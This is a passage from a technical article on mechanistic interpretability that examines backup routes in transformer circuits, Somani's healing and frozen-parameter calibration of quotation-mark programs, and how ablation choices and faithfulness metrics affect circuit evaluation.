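
Core-aware healing then failed twice, with the network still making the wrong choice on some prompts after 10,000 steps in each attempt. Somani fixed an accumulation bug in the training, added supervision of the full model's forward pass and continued training. The network then got all 1,280 prompts right, and its perplexity on ordinary text stayed below Somani's limit of 28.6 (it was 24.7 before the programs went in). The two earlier failures may have been due more to the bug than to the objective.

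But a more serious problem with the repaired run was that ablating both programs together didn't change any of the full model's choices. The penalties had only made the margins smaller. Somani later found that a route around the two heads had covered nearly all the prompts even before healing.

### Why a smaller margin may not change the answer

The two-route network shows how a penalty can seem to work but still leave a bypass. Its margin is w₁p + w₂q, where p comes from the program, q comes from another route, and p and q both equal 1. If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1.5, the margin is 2.0, and deleting p reduces it to 1.5.

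We now add a penalty of λw₂², where w₂ is the margin that remains without p. With λ at 0.6 and the full margin still at 2.0, w₂ settles at about 0.1, and the program's weight w₁ rises to 1.9. At that point the penalty pushes w₂ down by 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12 per step, and the loss for wrong answers pushes it up by 1/(1 + e²), which is also about 0.12.

The penalty has fallen by more than 99%, from 1.35 to 0.006, but deleting p leaves a margin of 0.1, so the network still gives the right answer. More training may reduce w₂ further, but the penalty stops reducing w₂ once it reaches zero, so it never makes the second route favour the wrong answer.

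In a real network, even a margin of 0.1 might be too small to produce the right choice every time. If the network has a constant bias of 0.3 toward double marks, deleting the program leaves a margin of 0.4 when the right mark is double and −0.2 when it is single, so half of the choices would be wrong. Somani's network got every choice right, so the remaining signal must have outweighed any such bias on all 1,280 prompts.

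A harsher penalty could reward the wrong answer whenever the program is missing, which would push w₂ down to, for example, −0.5. Deleting the program would then reverse the choice. But the second route would still carry the same information with its sign flipped, and the network would need the program partly to counteract a push toward the wrong answer that training had created.

Somani concludes that objectives alone can't tie a behaviour to a chosen mechanism at this scale. The evidence is one task in one model, and a single corrected run whose objective changed during the run. Somani reports no search over penalty weights. The larger model also differed from the small one in more than size, since 142 of its heads kept their learned attention.

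### Interchange intervention training

An ablation penalty requires the answer to get worse when the program is missing, but doesn't specify what the answer should become. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, developed a more specific method, interchange intervention training, to train a network to follow a known procedure, such as a short program, step by step.

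The researcher first matches each variable in the procedure with a part of the network. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. It runs the network on the base but gives one part the activation it has on the source, makes the same swap in the procedure, and penalises any difference between the two outputs:

interchange loss = Σ Loss(procedure on b with V from s, network on b with Π(V) from s)

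Here b is the base, s is the source, V is a variable in the procedure and Π(V) is the matching part of the network.

For example, the base might open with a double quotation mark and the source with a single one. If a program head is supposed to supply the type of mark, replacing its output on the base with its output on the source should make the network close the base with a single mark. The on-switch network fails this test because its program head has the same strength on both inputs, so the network still writes a double mark after the swap.

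*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to forecast the blood sugar of people with diabetes. It notes that an interchange loss of zero guarantees that the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the procedure correctly predicts the outcome of every such swap.

The guarantee doesn't cover parts of the network that have no counterpart in the procedure. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these parts can still affect the output. Suppose the procedure is 3x + 2, and the network computes

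output = v + a − b

where v is 3x + 2 and has a counterpart in the procedure, while a and b both equal x and have none. For an input of 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping in v from an input of 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the procedure predicts, so the interchange loss is zero. But swapping in a from that input gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5.

### The strict version

Gupta's team therefore added a strictness loss, which swaps a component outside the intended circuit and penalises the network if its output is no longer the right answer for the base:

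strictness loss = Σ Loss(right answer for b, network on b with U from s)

where U is a component with no counterpart in the procedure. Somani's penalties make the network rely more on the components inside the circuit, while the strictness loss makes it rely less on those outside.

The team used this objective to build 86 small transformers with known circuits, so that researchers could check whether circuit-discovery methods find them. Most of the circuits came from short programs, and one was a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

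In the 16 main models, a component's effect was measured by how often swapping it changed the output. With ordinary interchange training, some components outside the circuit had large effects. With the strict version, nearly all components outside the circuit had no effect, and the most influential of them changed 9% of outputs.

The researchers trained these models until they gave the required answer after every swap in the validation data, both inside and outside the circuit. But a network can reach that standard with a bypass in place. In the two-route example, plain healing ended with weights of 1.25 and 0.75. Suppose a source with the opposite answer gives each feature a value of −1:

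| Change | Margin for the base's answer | Required answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | Base's | Correct |
| p from the source | −0.50 | Source's | Correct |
| q from the source | 0.50 | Base's | Correct |
| p deleted | 0.75 | Not trained | Base's answer |

The network passes all three training tests, yet it still gives the right answer without p. The losses are stricter than this pass mark because, for any given w₁, they are lowest when w₂ is zero. Longer training would therefore keep weakening the bypass, but as in Somani's case, a weaker bypass may still determine the answer.

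Strict training could also miss a backup that activates only when the primary component's output disappears, because a swap replaces one normal output with another and may never trigger that backup. The strictness loss also swaps components outside the circuit one at a time while the circuit is working, so it can miss backups for the same reason that single ablations do.

Gupta and colleagues found signs that the network still depended on outside components when they used zero ablation. Mean ablation of single components gave results consistent with the swaps. In one model, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs, although swapping it had changed none. The team says this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely correct, but notes that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

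Removing all the components outside the circuit at once, by mean or zero ablation, also greatly reduced accuracy in some models, mainly those that output a number rather than a category. In one of these models, most outputs changed by between 0.1 and 0.5, and the team counted any change over 0.05 as an error. This doesn't prove that the outside components were doing part of the task, because removing so much at once can cause unrelated damage.

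These models show that training can produce a much clearer boundary around a circuit than ordinary networks have. When the team ran the same swaps on GPT-2 small, some components outside Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The trained models are useful for testing discovery methods because their circuits are largely known, but they are tiny and each performs only one task. A method that fails on them probably won't work on a language model, but success is much weaker evidence that it will.

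### Per-layer supervision

Interchange training requires the researcher to know the intended circuit. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to reduce compensation in general, without choosing a circuit first. Language models normally learn from the prediction they make after the last layer. Kerce also calculated a prediction after every earlier layer and added its error to the loss:

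loss = L₅ + 0.1 × Σ ((l + 1)/6) × Lₗ, for layers l = 0 to 4

Here Lₗ is the prediction error after layer l of a six-layer model. Kerce argues that ordinary training lets early layers leave decisions to later ones, creating redundant routes. Requiring each layer to make progress should give the layers more distinct roles. But a loss that rewards every layer for predicting the next word could also train several layers to produce the same answer.

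To test the idea, Kerce trained a control model with the same architecture and data but without the extra losses. Kerce then zeroed pairs of attention heads and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

| Task | Test cases | With per-layer supervision | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Winograd sentences | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

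Winograd sentences contain a pronoun that a reader can resolve only with general knowledge. Kerce describes the effects as 5 to 23 times larger under per-layer supervision and takes this as evidence that the extra losses stop the network from masking the damage.

These ratios are uncertain. The 23-fold ratio comes from the Winograd sentences, where the control's effect is close to zero and the 95% interval for the supervised model runs from −0.38% to 3.12%, so the true average effect could be zero. The capitalisation result rests on eight cases, and a chart in the same paper gives the effects as −2.7% and −0.7% instead of −11.4% and −2.1%. The chart also shows one effect that was larger in the control, where zeroing the heads that Kerce associates with capitalisation lowered performance on gender by 3.3%, compared with 0.2% in the supervised model.

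The choice of heads makes it harder still to attribute the difference to self-repair. All of them are in the last layer, so only that layer's MLP and the final LayerNorm could respond to the ablation. Small effects in the control could mean that these components compensated, or equally that the heads contributed little. Kerce doesn't measure the heads' direct effects, which would distinguish the two explanations. The paper also uses the same head numbers for both models and doesn't say whether Kerce identified the heads separately in each. Head 5.4 could easily have different functions in two networks trained with different losses.

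Kerce sometimes claims that per-layer supervision exposes structure that ordinary training hides, and sometimes that it creates such structure. The experiment compares two separately trained networks, so it can support only the claim that the extra losses change how a network divides up its work. If a head matters more in the supervised model, that doesn't show that the matching head in the control was doing the same work while a backup hid its importance. The control isn't a standard transformer either, because it has learned gates on its attention heads and keeps the original token vectors separate from everything the layers add.

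## Telling a learned bypass from one that was already there

After the corrected run of core-aware healing, Somani's GPT-2-scale network picked the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts, with or without its two program heads. Healing might have created this bypass, or the original model might have had it before the programs went in. The healed network's answers would be the same either way, so Somani ablated the same two heads in the original model.

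### The audit of the untouched model

With the outputs of heads 7.11 and 9.0 both set to zero, the untouched model still made the right choice on 1,256 prompts, or 98.1%. Most of the bypass was therefore older than the healing. The numbers of right choices at each stage were:

| Network | Nothing ablated | Both heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Not stated | 1,256 |
| Programs installed, no training | 1,257 | 1,256 |
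| After core-aware healing | 1,280 | 1,280 |

The two counts of 1,256 had to be equal. Installing a program changes only where a head attends, so the first two networks are identical once both heads' outputs are zero. The match is a useful check that Somani installed the programs correctly, but it adds no new evidence of a backup route.

The second row shows the network with the programs added, before any training. It got 23 prompts wrong, all among the 24 that the backup route had missed, so the programs had corrected only one answer.

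After healing, the network also answered the last 24 prompts correctly with both programs ablated. The same ablation had produced wrong answers before healing, so the network learned a bypass on those prompts. The number of correct choices without the programs rose and only the margins shrank, even though the objective penalised the network for doing well without them.

For the other 1,256 prompts, the audit shows that a backup route existed before healing. But healing changed weights throughout the network and may have strengthened that route, altered it or built another. To find out which, a researcher would have to identify the components of the old route, which Somani doesn't do, and ablate them in the healed network.

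A learned bypass is a fault in the training procedure that a better procedure can avoid. If the bypass was already there, it is redundancy in the original model, and training it away makes the network less like the one the researcher wanted to explain.

### What the backup route may depend on

Somani also ablated the whole selected circuit instead of just its two heads. The network then chose correctly on 710 prompts. Always giving the same answer would score 640, because the prompts are evenly split between the two marks. The backup route therefore mostly fails without the rest of the circuit.

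The backup route plausibly shares upstream parts with the circuit. Heads 7.11 and 9.0 carry information about the opening mark to the end of the text, but an earlier component has to detect which type of mark it was. In the circuit that Somani eventually verified, the MLP in the first layer (MLP 0) does this. If other heads can also read the type of mark from MLP 0's output, they would keep working when heads 7.11 and 9.0 are ablated, but ablating MLP 0 as well would cut off every route.

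Somani didn't test this directly. A more mundane explanation is that zeroing many components at once can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to quotation marks.

Another result in the same paper seems inconsistent with the figure of 710 out of 1,280 (55.5%). Before installing the programs, Somani ablated "the selected circuit" and found that the full model still agreed with the right answer 93.75% of the time. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The higher one may come from a different set of prompts, since 93.75% is exactly 15 out of 16 and Somani's defective pilot data contained only 16 distinct prompts.

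Rescaling can't explain the backup route, because this model has no LayerNorm. The other heads and the MLPs may respond to the ablation, or they may have been supplying the same information all along. In the second case, the model has two parallel routes and no self-repair takes place. Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments could distinguish these cases, but Somani's count of correct choices can't.

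### Freezing everything outside the programs

Somani then stopped trying to heal the whole network and used constrained calibration instead. This method freezes every parameter outside the program heads and trains only parameters whose effect disappears when those heads are ablated. Somani recorded hashes of the frozen parameters before and after training. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing even one number in the data almost certainly changes the code, so matching hashes are good evidence that the frozen parameters stayed the same.

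A short derivation shows what the freezing achieves. Write the network's output on prompt x as

output = R(x, h₁, h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two program heads and R is the rest of the network, all of it frozen. The trainable parameters affect the result only through h₁ and h₂. If g₁ is a trainable gain, for example, the first head writes

h₁ = g₁ Σⱼ aⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where the program fixes the attention weights aⱼ. Ablating both heads sets h₁ and h₂ to zero, whatever values g₁, W_O and W_V have. The output is then R(x, 0, 0), which contains no trainable parameter at all. So for every prompt x,

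ablated network after training = R(x, 0, 0) = ablated network before training

If the trained network can answer a prompt without either program, it could already do so before training. Somani checked that the ablated network's choices and margins were bit-for-bit identical before and after training.

### Why a penalty can't give the same guarantee

The two-route network from the earlier sections shows the difference. Its margin is w₁p + w₂q, where p comes from the program, q comes from another route, and both equal 1. Suppose w₁ starts at 0.5 and a researcher freezes w₂ at 0.2. Three steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 raise w₁ to about 1.31 and the margin from 0.70 to 1.51. Deleting p leaves a margin of 0.2 both before and after training. When both weights were free to change, three steps raised the second route's margin from 0 to 0.75.

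A penalty on w₂ only competes with the loss for wrong answers, so the outcome depends on the penalty's weight, the length of training and the training prompts. The identity doesn't depend on any of these, and it also holds for prompts that never appear in training.

But freezing has no effect on an existing bypass. In the example, the second route still gives the right answer with its margin of 0.2, and in Somani's model the backup route still handles 1,256 prompts.

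The identity applies only when both program heads are ablated together. If a researcher ablates head 7.11 alone, the trained parameters of head 9.0 are still active, and 9.0 could have learned during training to perform 7.11's function.

It also depends on zero ablation. Under mean ablation, the substitute output changes when training changes W_V or W_O, so the formula again includes trainable parameters.

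The identity also doesn't make the network use its programs. If training reduced both heads' gains to zero, the network would still get 1,256 prompts right. Somani guarded against this by requiring the extracted circuit to give the right answers when run alone, without the backup route.

### Three levels of calibration

Somani tried three sets of trainable parameters, from smallest to largest. The first had one gain per head, which multiplies the head's whole output, so training adjusted two numbers. The second had a separate gain for each channel. The third was the heads' W_V and W_O matrices, which hold about 197,000 numbers in a model of this size.

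| Trainable parameters | Full model | Circuit alone | Both heads ablated | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gains | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,256 | 25.67 |
| Gain per channel | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,256 | 25.72 |
| W_V and W_O | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,256 | 25.57 |

Ablating the whole circuit left 710 correct choices in every version. The constant 1,256 follows from the identity, so it confirms that the freezing worked.

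The result with two gains is the most informative. Adjusting two numbers corrected all 23 errors, and two numbers are too few to store 23 answers. This suggests that the programs were already pushing towards the right mark on those prompts, but with the wrong strength. Somani adopted the third version as the final model because it had the lowest perplexity, but that version has more room to fit peculiarities of the list because it has many more adjustable numbers and was trained and tested on the same prompts.

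All three versions predict ordinary text slightly worse than the model did before the programs were inserted, when its perplexity was 24.67. Somani chose the programs for quotation marks, but they control where the two heads attend on every kind of text, so they may have disrupted anything else the heads did. The unexplained ablation that left 93.75% agreement had a perplexity of 25.46, slightly better than any calibrated version, so the programs may be no better than a deletion on ordinary text.

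Ablating both programs in the final model changes 24 of its 1,280 choices (1.9%). On the other prompts, the programs may widen the margin, but the model makes the same choice without them.

Calibration also had an easy starting point, because the backup route already covered nearly everything in the full model. If a behaviour had no backup and the programs supplied only part of what the original heads did, adjusting the heads' readouts might not be enough, and the frozen layers couldn't adapt. So far, Somani has only suggested that behaviours spread widely through a network may need a different kind of fine-tuning, one that moves the behaviour into the program while preserving this kind of identity.

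### A test that Somani changed

Somani had planned to require that each program head matter on its own. Head 9.0 failed this requirement because removing it changed no choices. When the circuit was run alone, removing head 7.11 reduced its score from 1,280 to 640.

Somani then replaced the requirement with four others. The identity had to hold, ablating both programs together had to change some of the answers, ablating the whole circuit had to change some too, and every connection within the circuit had to be necessary. In Somani's view, the identity had already ruled out a new bypass. Forcing head 9.0 to matter would have given the model a dependence the original lacked.

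The second point is sound, since a model that never needed head 9.0 shouldn't be expected to need its replacement. The first goes a little too far, because the identity applies to removing both heads, while the abandoned test was about removing one.

Somani is open about changing the test after seeing a result, but the change also weakens the value of fixing the test in advance. The new requirement for the pair of programs is not very demanding, since the model passes it with 24 changed answers. The change makes little difference to the final circuit, though, because head 9.0 dropped out when Somani extracted the circuit again.

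### The three-edge circuit

The circuit that remained has three connections, or edges:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits

MLP 0 turns the embedding of an opening quotation mark into features that indicate the mark's type. The program selects the mark's position, and the head's learned weights use those features to favor the matching closing mark. Somani notes that other researchers found a circuit with the same outline in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, but doesn't claim that the two circuits are the same mechanism.

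Somani proved four properties of this circuit:

| Property | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit chooses the same mark as a symbolic reference program | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Changes that are irrelevant to the task don't alter the choice | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any edge alters the choice on at least one prompt | 640 prompts for each edge |
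| Robustness | Small changes to the final residual stream don't alter the choice | Holds for changes of up to 0.01 in every coordinate |

Somani calls prompts that show an edge is necessary "witnesses". Each of the three edges has exactly 640 witnesses, probably because the circuit is a single chain. Cutting any link stops information about the opening mark from reaching the output, so the circuit gives the same answer every time, which is wrong for half of the prompts. The necessity result is therefore much less surprising than the equivalence result. It also concerns the circuit running alone, where no backup route is available.

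### The robustness calculation

Without a final LayerNorm, each logit is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final residual stream. Let dᵢ be the difference between the right mark's weight and the wrong mark's weight on coordinate i. If a disturbance can move every coordinate by up to ε, the worst one moves each coordinate in the harmful direction, and the margin becomes

worst margin = margin − ε Σᵢ |dᵢ|

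The choice is safe as long as the margin stays above zero after the disturbance, so the disturbance must be less than the original margin divided by Σᵢ |dᵢ|. With three coordinates, weight differences of 2, −1 and 1, and a margin of 0.1, the sum is 4 and the limit is 0.025. A disturbance of 0.01 could lower that margin to 0.06 but no further.

In Somani's circuit, the limit ranges from 0.0151 to 0.0364 across the prompts, with a median of 0.0226. The residual stream near the output of the full model has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the guaranteed tolerance of 0.01 is about 3% of that. The guarantee covers numerical changes inside the network but not changes to the wording of a prompt.

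Once the circuit has this form, the proof takes little work. For a given prompt, the program's selection is fixed, and exact arithmetic with fractions determines whether each LeakyReLU input is positive or negative, which leaves only addition and multiplication. The full set of checks took 67 seconds, and the solver did no measurable searching. Somani acknowledges that running all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare the circuit's choices with the program's. The formal method adds exact arithmetic and a guarantee about every small disturbance, which no finite number of test runs could provide.

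### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers the altered model's circuit on the listed prompts. Somani doesn't claim that the original head 7.11 followed the program's rule, or that the unmodified model contains this three-edge circuit.

The proof also doesn't extend to prompts outside the list. Somani has a counterexample, a short synthetic input on which the verified property fails. The proof covers only the choice between two marks, not the rest of the vocabulary. It also doesn't cover brackets, the other task, which Somani hasn't verified at this scale.

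A proof about the circuit running alone doesn't establish whether the full model depends on that circuit. It can't reveal the backup route, because the calculation leaves out every component outside the circuit. The evidence about the full model comes from measurements, in which it gets all 1,280 prompts right, and 1,256 right without the programs.

Somani predicted in an earlier blog post, *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, that "if a bypass exists, formal search will find a concrete counterexample". At GPT-2 scale, ordinary ablation runs revealed the bypass instead. A solver could have found it only by checking the whole network with the programs removed, which Somani's method avoids because analysing the whole network is intractable.

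The same post proposes that researchers should be able to determine whether a behaviour can occur without the mechanism they have identified. The audit does this for the listed prompts, and the behaviour can occur without the mechanism on 1,256 of them. But the post also says verification should establish that a mechanism is sufficient, without requiring it to be the only one, and the three-edge circuit meets that weaker standard.

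Other verification work has the same limitation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that such methods certify how a model or a discovered circuit behaves without identifying a unique true circuit, and that they currently work only on small models. Some of them guarantee that the circuit and model agree over a continuous range of inputs, whereas Somani's guarantee covers a list of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also describes Transformer Programs, an approach that restricts a network's design and training so that the trained network can be converted into a discrete program. Converting the whole network would leave no neural part that could contain a bypass, but the researcher has to build the network that way from the start.

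### How much support the result has

The audit and the calibration come from one researcher working on one model and one task. No independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Hayes and colleagues did the closest independent work, but it isn't a replication, because they judged programs by similar attention patterns and overall performance.

Somani has released the code, a verification record for each prompt, and hashes of the frozen parameters, so others could check much of the result. The counts and the explanation for the 710 need replication, but the identity does not, because it follows from which parameters training can change.

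It would also help to test the programs' influence directly, for example with the swap used in interchange intervention training. A researcher could replace the program heads' outputs with those from a prompt that has the opposite opening mark, then see whether the model's choice changes. If it didn't, the backup route would be outweighing the programs. Somani doesn't report this test, and the ablation counts fit either outcome on most of the prompts.

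## What a faithfulness score leaves open

Somani's three-edge circuit gives the right answer on every prompt when it runs alone, although the full model rarely needs the program heads. A high faithfulness score shows only that a circuit is sufficient after the researcher ablates everything else in a particular way, and the ablation may create the route that the score measures.

Suppose a model has three components and this margin between two names:

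margin = 3a + 2.9b(1 − d)

The first component copies the right name (a = 1), the second signals that the name has been copied (d = 1), and the third is a backup with its own copy of the right name (b = 1). In the intact model the margin is 3, and the backup adds nothing because d is 1. Suppose a researcher reports the backup as the circuit and tests it by setting a and d to zero. The margin is 2.9, so the circuit recovers 97% of the model's performance. But deleting the backup from the intact model leaves the margin at 3, because the model uses this circuit only when the rest is ablated.

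Real backups are rarely so clear-cut, but Rushing and Nanda's iterative-inference hypothesis includes a "done" signal of this kind.

Mean ablation would have exposed the mistake. If d is 1 on every prompt, mean ablation keeps it at 1 and the backup stays off. The first component's output averages to 0 over prompts with different names, so a and the margin both become 0. The same circuit therefore scores 97% under zero ablation and 0% under mean ablation.

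### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit also depends on their method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders rescored the same circuit using variations of that method. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. This left in place some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads straight to the name movers. When Miller's team ablated every connection outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the circuit alone scored the right name above the wrong one by a much wider margin than the full model does.

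Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, and ablating heads at every token position gave lower scores than ablating them only at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and the number of prompts used to calculate the mean.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. Calculating a score for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which can hide large disagreements on individual prompts. Miller's team found prompts on which the IOI circuit scored over 10,000%, presumably because the model's margin was close to zero.

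Miller's team found the same sensitivity in the Docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it ranked the right name first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The score dropped sharply when Miller's team restricted the circuit's heads to the token positions it specifies. When they switched from resample to mean ablation, the score of the version of the circuit defined by connections rose greatly.

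An example with a known answer suggests that none of these ablation methods is simply the correct one. The example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the preceding characters are x's. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the circuit can leave the connection out, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection. Three discovery methods based on resample ablation had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but only because earlier researchers had defined that circuit by zero ablation. When the circuit was defined by resample ablation instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

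Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to remove some of the arbitrariness by choosing the substitute value that does the least harm. They distinguish two ways an ablation can damage a model. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing supplies misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state it never encountered in training. Miller's team saw an extreme case in a circuit for naming an athlete's sport. Mean ablation could reduce accuracy to 33%, which is chance among three sports, while resample ablation reduced it to 0% by pushing the model towards a particular wrong sport.

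Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component held at a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over inputs. No substitute chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. A random substitute's loss is an average over the losses of many constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them.

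For the median component in the IOI task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant also contains no information about the input. If they are right, most of the damage in a typical ablation experiment comes from the substitute value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation among its options for finding circuits.

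Optimal ablation reduces spoofing, but it makes primary components look nearly irrelevant when they have a good backup. Li and Janson want to know how well the model could have done without a component, and a model with a good backup could have done well. In the three-component example, the best constant for the "done" signal is 0, because this switches the backup on. Ablating a and d together then lowers the margin only from 3 to 2.9, whereas mean ablation lowers it to 0.

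### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a model works should also get the wrong answer when the model does. Average scores barely test this on IOI, because GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and the prompts it gets wrong. The second figure, called error agreement, counts only cases where the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the model.

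For Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, the results were:

| Ablation outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

(The faithfulness of 0.956 isn't comparable with the earlier 87%, because Zhang's team rescaled the score so that an empty circuit gets zero.)

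A coin flip between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, the circuit reproduces far fewer than half, since it usually gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one. It reproduces more errors under resample ablation, but it also disagrees with the model on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, so some of the extra agreement on errors may be chance.

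The errors are also not just close calls that a slight disturbance could change. When the team compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally uncertain, the circuit under mean ablation still matched the model's output on 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

Automated methods had the same problem on IOI, even when their objective was to match the model's whole output distribution. A circuit with 6,498 connections reproduced 41.7% of the model's errors under mean ablation. Giving errors half the total weight during one automated search raised agreement on the model's errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered it on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

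Not every circuit shows this gap. One Docstring circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. On multiple-choice science questions, matching correct answers and errors by how close the decision was removed part of the gap. The IOI result shows that a circuit with a high score can omit most of what makes the model fail, but it doesn't show that every circuit does.

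Zhang and colleagues searched for heads missing from the IOI circuit. They used 63 rules, each restoring one head's output at one kind of position, such as the recipient's name. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41.3%, and simply shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reached 20.4%.

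The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but lost agreement on 106 prompts that the model got right, so it matched the model on only 31 more prompts overall. On another fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point limit the team had set.

Still, the added heads showed how some errors arise. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Some of the added heads read the object word, here "bone", and change what the S-inhibition heads pass on, so that the name movers copy the repeated name. Transferring only this change to the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. Replacing the information from the object word with information from "snack" corrected the answer on 107 of them. Holding the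 S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement eliminated 68 of those corrections.

The original circuit therefore describes how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, but omits some of the influences that can cause it to choose the wrong one. Error agreement is also useful when a model has two routes that fail on different prompts, because the model's errors may indicate which route determines the output. It can't distinguish between routes that make the same mistakes, and Zhang's team considers it a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

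### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

If ordinary networks spread a behaviour over too many parts, researchers can train networks that are easier to analyse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

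They then extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. Their pruning method works on very small units, such as single neurons and single channels of the residual stream. It gives every unit an on-off switch and freezes the output of each switched-off unit at its average over the pretraining data. It then adjusts the switches to keep the task loss low with as few active units as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense ones.

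The circuit for closing a string has just 12 units and 9 connections. The first MLP produces one signal for whether a quotation mark is present and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Somani recognised the outline of this circuit in the three-edge one.

Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test and ablated only the circuit. The loss rose steeply, so the rest of the model had no backup that could fully replace the circuit. A faithfulness score alone wouldn't have provided this evidence.

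Their study of nested lists also tested whether a circuit could predict new errors in the unpruned model. In that circuit, an attention head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The team reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting new errors is a much harder test for a circuit than reproducing familiar right answers.

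Even so, the team says its circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Redwood Research introduced in 2022. The team defends mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural internal state should usually hurt performance. If so, mean ablation would make a good circuit look worse more often than it made a bad circuit look good.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post by Jacob Drori, challenges that defence. Drori trained small two-layer models on children's stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning could also find circuits for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. The model had presumably learned to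 represent gender, and by choosing what to delete, the pruning could connect this information to an output the model would never normally produce.

Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. In the intact model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, it spread its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still worked, but only because the remaining units responded to names and almost nothing else. Other units changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the intact model and to female names in the circuit.

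The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such sentences the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they had used the second rule although the model evidently relied on the first.

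LayerNorm made it easier to prune the models down to small circuits because, as in self-repair, it magnifies whatever remains after a deletion. A few units can then produce a confident answer that originally needed many. When Drori held the LayerNorm scales at their values in the intact model, the circuits needed many more units to reach the same loss, but they weren't reliably more faithful. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model and worse in another.

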